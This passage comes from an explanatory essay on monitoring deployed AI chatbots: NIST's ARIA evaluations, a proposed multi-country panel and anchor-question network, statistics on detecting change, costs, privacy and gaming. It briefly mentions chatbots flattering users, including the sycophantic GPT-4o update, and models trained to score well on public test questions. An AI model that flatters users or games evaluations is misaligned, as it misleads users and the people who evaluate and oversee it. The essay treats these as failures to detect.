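The fixed prompts made the travel planner and the TV guide look safer than field testing did, and the meal planner look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner's users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, that the model may handle single automated prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not resemble real requests. The last two explanations have some support, because one of the prompts is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes sense only as a reply to an earlier answer.

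Field testers and annotators also disagreed. Testers were more positive than annotators about the travel and meal planners but more negative about the TV guide. A correction that assumed users are always too generous would have pushed the testers' score for the TV guide even further below the annotators'.

These scores can't support much more than that. They draw on only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and Greenberg and colleagues rule out using them to rank models because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty. The overall score is the highest of the three levels, so the meal planner gets 6.30 because of the fixed prompts alone, whereas an average would have given it 4.16. Annotators also answered "unable to determine" about 15% of the time when deciding whether an application had broken its rules.

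ARIA's field testing is also closer to a controlled experiment than to live use, because NIST chose the tasks. But ARIA shows that one programme can collect all three kinds of evidence about the same application. The work is continuing, and NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the ARIA red-teaming exercise, which enrolled 457 US residents, and a later one that the Singapore government helped to run. The Singapore exercise looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages, and its results supplied material for new benchmarks. A permanent network would run such exercises regularly and use the results in the same way.

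### What to monitor, and how often

In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort the results into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors: whether it serves people well and is transparent to them
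- security: whether it resists attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

An outside network could evaluate much of functionality and human factors, because it can ask questions and talk to users. It could test security only partly, since it wouldn't see most attacks. Large-scale impacts are the hardest to evaluate, because a million conversations don't show what would have happened to employment or education without the product.

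Rao and colleagues leave open several practical questions from workshop participants, who asked how to reduce the burden on users, how to balance automated checks with human ones, and how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others complained that evaluations by outsiders are often one-off. The answers probably depend on the kind of evidence. A program can easily repeat a fixed question every day, but a person who has to rate every conversation will soon stop.

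### What governments and the law could contribute

A network can collect its own conversations, but only companies know how many people use their products and for what. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should link information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. If a government knew how many people used chatbots for medical questions, it could compare that number with the reported injuries.

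Stein and colleagues point out that voluntary cooperation is lighter-touch and more flexible than mandatory requests, but can give a biased picture if some companies share more than others. They suggest the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model because it lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Their data can contribute to the provider's "post-market monitoring", meaning monitoring after release. However, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

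Most everyday chatbot use falls outside the high-risk category, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the code requires post-market monitoring as part of risk analysis. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) counts the AI Act among the policies that call for public feedback after release, but says that such policies give only high-level direction. A company could meet a general duty to gather feedback with a thumbs-down button, which wouldn't produce a reliable failure rate.

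Some laws and proposals would give outsiders a larger role. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which a state department may approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. *The Law of Stop* also cites a proposal from The Future Society, a policy organisation, to build infrastructure for sharing incident data across borders and to create a legal right of access to it.

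### Reports modelled on drug and aviation safety

In the United States, people can report health problems after a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, and aviation has a similar system for safety reports. Dai and colleagues propose one for AI. People would report bad experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator would combine the reports, and certain patterns would trigger action. As of June 2025, they knew of no such scheme in mainstream use. Existing incident databases mostly collect news events about any AI system, so they contain little information about how one product behaves from day to day.

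Users' online complaints about the overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 show the kind of problem such reports can reveal. But problems spread on social media when they make a good post. A chatbot's slightly wrong advice about tenancy law will probably not go viral, even if it misleads many more people.

Vaccine reports also depend on a baseline. Investigators look for a condition that people report more often than expected, as happened with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines. Chatbots have no such baseline. Suppose product A has 10 million users and attracts 60 reports of invented legal cases, while product B has 2 million users and attracts 30. B has two and a half times as many reports per user. B may be worse, or it may have more lawyers among its users. Usage figures and ratings of randomly chosen conversations would help to distinguish these explanations.

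Someone also has to act on the reports. Stein and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration can add a warning label to a drug or take it off the market. They also cite evidence that accident investigation sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. A monitoring network couldn't withdraw a chatbot, so it would have to pass serious findings to regulators and publish them.

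Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies gaps in how organisations define, monitor and report incidents, and offers a reporting template as a starting point for common rules.

### A workable design

The table separates what exists from what would be new.

| Part of the network | What exists | What is only proposed |
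|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | AI Watchman's regular rounds, the broadcasters' two studies | Weekly questions through the real products in many countries |
| Users' ratings | MonitrLLM's two-week pilot | A lasting panel that rates randomly drawn conversations |
| Expert review | ARIA's annotators, the broadcasters' journalists | Regular review of panel members' conversations |
| Public reports | Databases of news events | A channel that combines individual reports about one product |
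| New test items | Material from the Singapore exercise | A routine for turning live failures into tests |

Suppose ten countries take part. A university, consumer group or broadcaster runs the work in each country, and one small central office maintains the shared questions and grading guide.

Every week, each body asks each product 300 anchor questions, ten times each, through newly created accounts. Two hundred are translations of shared questions, and 100 concern local matters such as tenancy law or how to register to vote. If a product normally answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has about a one in 15,700 chance of getting five or more of the ten answers wrong. With 300 questions a week, an alarm set at five wrong answers would go off by chance about once a year. Panel members could paste a few of the same questions into their own accounts to show whether stored information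 changes the answers.

The panel consists of ordinary users recruited to match the product's user base as closely as possible. The network uses software to pick some of their conversations at random, soon after they end, and asks each person what they wanted, whether they got it and whether they had to correct the product. A week later, it asks some of them whether they used the answer and, if so, whether they regretted it. If the software is a browser extension, it would miss conversations in phone apps, so the network would need another way to sample those, such as asking people at random times of day to share their latest conversation.

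Experts then read about 200 of these conversations a week, checking for factual errors that the user may have missed. Some conversations are chosen at random and the rest come from risky subjects such as medicine, so the results are weighted to match the mix of subjects in the whole sample. Anyone, on the panel or not, can report a problem through the open channel.

Suppose three people in Lisbon report that a chatbot told them to call 192, Brazil's number for an ambulance, instead of Portugal's 112. Staff ask 40 versions of the question through Portuguese accounts and get the wrong number 14 times. They find only two requests for an emergency number among the panel's recent conversations. This suggests that such requests are rare, but two are far too few to estimate how often the mistake happens in use. The Portuguese body warns the company and writes 20 new test questions. Its partners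 adapt them for Spanish, French and other languages that several countries share, where the same fault may exist.

The new questions should stay separate from the anchor questions. If the network kept adding questions that one product had failed to the anchor set, the average score would fall even if every product stayed the same. That product would also score worse than its rivals. The new questions are useful for checking whether the company has fixed the fault and whether the fault comes back.

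### Which evidence to rely on

No single part of the network should lead on every question.

| Question | Leading evidence | Useful check | Main weakness of the leading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better at a defined task? | The same questions for both models, weighted by use | Users' blind votes | Real requests may leave out details that the test includes |
| Has a product changed without notice? | Weekly anchor questions | Panel ratings and public reports | It misses changes on subjects the questions don't cover |
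| How often does the product fail in everyday use? | Panel ratings of random conversations, corrected by expert review | Company logs read with the same grading guide | People may not respond, and some won't share |
| What problems has nobody thought of? | Public reports and red teaming | A search of the random sample for similar cases | The number of reports doesn't give a rate |
| How common could a rare, severe harm be? | Targeted tests, combined with how often the situation arises in company logs | Replay of real conversations and incident reports | The test may not resemble the real situation |

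When the leading evidence and the check conflict, the network should investigate before it publishes a conclusion. For example, if anchor scores stay flat while the panel's failure rate rises, users may have started making harder requests.

Even after a year, the panel would be poor at detecting rare harms. If users completed 1,000 ratings a week for a year and reported no cases of a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 17,000, assuming that the ratings are independent and that users always recognise the harm. The panel would almost certainly miss a chatbot that encouraged one in 100,000 users to stop taking a vital medicine. Test writers can create that situation on purpose, but they need the company's logs to know how often it arises.

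### How small a change the panel could detect

Suppose the panel returns 2,000 ratings of one product each week, and the failure rate rises from 10% to 12%. The standard error of the difference between the two weeks is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0099$$

Dividing the two-point rise by this error gives $z \approx 2.0$. A standard test at the 5% level requires 1.96, so the rise is barely detectable. Almost half the time, the measured difference will fall below the threshold by chance, and the network would miss the rise.

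In practice the panel would do worse. If only half of the people respond, the network gets 1,000 ratings. These also carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, because someone who spends the week on one difficult project may have several bad conversations. The design effect measures this loss:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's ratings. Six ratings each with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.5, so the 1,000 ratings are worth about 667 independent ones. Now $z \approx 1.2$, and the network would detect the rise only about one time in five. It could still detect a rise from 10% to 15% about four times in five.

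To detect the two-point rise that reliably, the network would need about 3,800 independent ratings a week. With the same clustering and response rate, that would take 5,800 completed ratings and 11,500 requests. Asking 5,800 people for one rating each would reduce both the clustering and the burden on each person, but the network would have to recruit six times as many people.

Comparing the new week with the average of the previous ten would raise $z$ without collecting more ratings, from 2.0 to 2.6 with the full 2,000 ratings and from 1.2 to 1.5 with the smaller panel. But this works only if the failure rate was steady for those ten weeks.

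The calculation also supports working across borders. If all ten countries have the smaller panel and the product gets worse everywhere, the combined data give $z \approx 3.7$, so the decline is easy to detect. If only the Portuguese answers get worse, the combined rate rises by just 0.2 points, and the Portuguese panel's own $z$ is still a weak 1.2. Anchor questions in Portuguese would be more likely to catch the problem, provided they covered the affected subject.

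A larger panel wouldn't correct the bias from who chooses to respond. Suppose 10% of users have a failed conversation and half of all users reply. Then a news story about chatbot mistakes makes people more willing to report failures, raising the response rate among users with a failed conversation from 50% to 61%. The measured failure rate rises from 10% to 12% even though the product hasn't changed. The network should therefore publish response rates and, when the measured failure rate jumps, offer a random group of non-responders more money to reply.

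### What to fund first

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence deserves the most effort. Schwartz and colleagues argue for field testing, in which researchers observe hundreds or thousands of people using a system over days or weeks. Red teaming can find a failure, and field testing can then show how often it happens in regular use. Benchmarks reveal almost nothing about how people interpret an answer or act on it, and the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed how much can go wrong at that stage.

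Field tests are slow, however, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people see them as expensive compared with benchmarking. One participant in NIST's workshops said that approval for studies with people can take months, and by then a company may have replaced the model. Field testing is therefore best for questions whose answers should still hold for later models, such as whether people notice when a confident answer is wrong.

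Regular probing with fixed questions, by contrast, is quick and cheap, and it saves answers that Metaxa and Engler warn would otherwise be lost. But it tracks only what the question writers thought to ask about.

Others want the people who use AI to decide what counts as success. The Collective Intelligence Project's essay *Assessing Large Language Models* argues that many more kinds of people should help decide which uses researchers study, and it supports a "Global AI Observatory". A group of farmers might care whether a chatbot knows the local planting season, which a laboratory in California is unlikely to test. But farmers and law students may define success so differently that their failure rates can't sensibly be compared. Users who decide what matters may also reward flattery. Letting communities write local questions, while everyone also answers a common set, would keep some of the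 benefit and still allow comparison.

Controlled simulators put every model in the same situation, including dangerous ones, and let researchers change one detail at a time. They can also run before release, when a company can fix faults before they harm anyone. These are strong reasons to use them first, but researchers have to check a simulator's realism against real use. OpenAI's copies of coding sessions came close to the originals, while simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare in the medical trial. A simulator is probably more reliable when the failure depends on the model's own actions than when it depends on how a person responds.

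Much of this disagreement is about which decision matters most. A company deciding whether to release a model needs simulators, and a regulator deciding whether a released product is safe enough needs evidence from users. An independent network with little money should probably start with the anchor questions, because data from a missed week can't be collected later. It should add the random panel next, since outsiders have plenty of benchmark scores but very few unbiased estimates of failure in everyday use. It could then focus field tests on a few uses where mistakes have serious consequences.

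### Privacy, cost, access and gaming

Conversations can reveal illnesses, affairs and other people's secrets. Stein and colleagues suggest either asking people to donate their data or analysing it in ways that protect privacy. Panel members could see each conversation before it leaves their device and delete anything they don't want to share. Removing names isn't enough, because times and details can still identify someone. Asking for consent also changes the sample, since people will withhold the most sensitive conversations. The network could reduce this problem by letting people rate a conversation without sharing it. The rating would still count towards the failure rate, though experts couldn't check it.

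The cost depends mainly on how much people read. Suppose a rating takes four minutes and pays $1. Paying a panel for 2,000 ratings a week would cost about $104,000 a year, and expert review of 200 conversations a week at $25 each would add $260,000. Ten countries would together pay about $3.6 million a year for one product, before salaries and software. Automated graders could assess every shared conversation so that experts review only a smaller sample, but this would save little if the graders were poor. Rao and colleagues report that cost leads some organisations to avoid monitoring, so a modest panel that lasts may be better than a large one that closes after a year.

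Companies can also make access difficult by forbidding scripts in their apps or closing the accounts that run them. Staff could instead collect the anchor answers by hand. At a minute each, 3,000 answers a week would take 50 hours, which is tedious but possible for one product. Company logs are harder to replace. A company could keep its conversations private, run the network's grader on a random sample and publish only the totals. To check that the company had done this honestly, the network could compare the company's labels with its own on conversations that panel members agreed to share.

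Gaming is a harder problem. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. A company could train its model on the anchor questions and change nothing else. To detect this, the network could publish half of the questions and keep the other half secret. If a product improved from 80% to 95% on the 150 public questions but only from 80% to 82% on the secret ones, the company probably targeted the public set.

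The secret questions won't stay secret, though, because each one ends up in the company's logs. An account that asks 300 test questions every Monday is also easy to recognise. The network would have to replace some of the secret questions each month, publish the retired ones so that outsiders could check them, and spread the questions over many accounts. The panel is harder to game, since a company can't easily do well on random conversations without serving its users better. A company could still please users with flattery, which is one reason to have experts read a subsample.

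Rivals or activists could flood the open channel with false reports. If staff treat reports only as leads and try to reproduce each problem before publishing it, the false reports would waste their time but not change any published rate.

Governments can interfere too. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an ARIA exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The results stayed unpublished, reportedly because of political pressure. Kennedy and colleagues later described what appears to be the same exercise, but called the government partner "undisclosed". Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. Members of a network could agree on publication dates in advance and each hold a copy of the shared results, so that pressure on one of them wouldn't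 keep the findings from the public.
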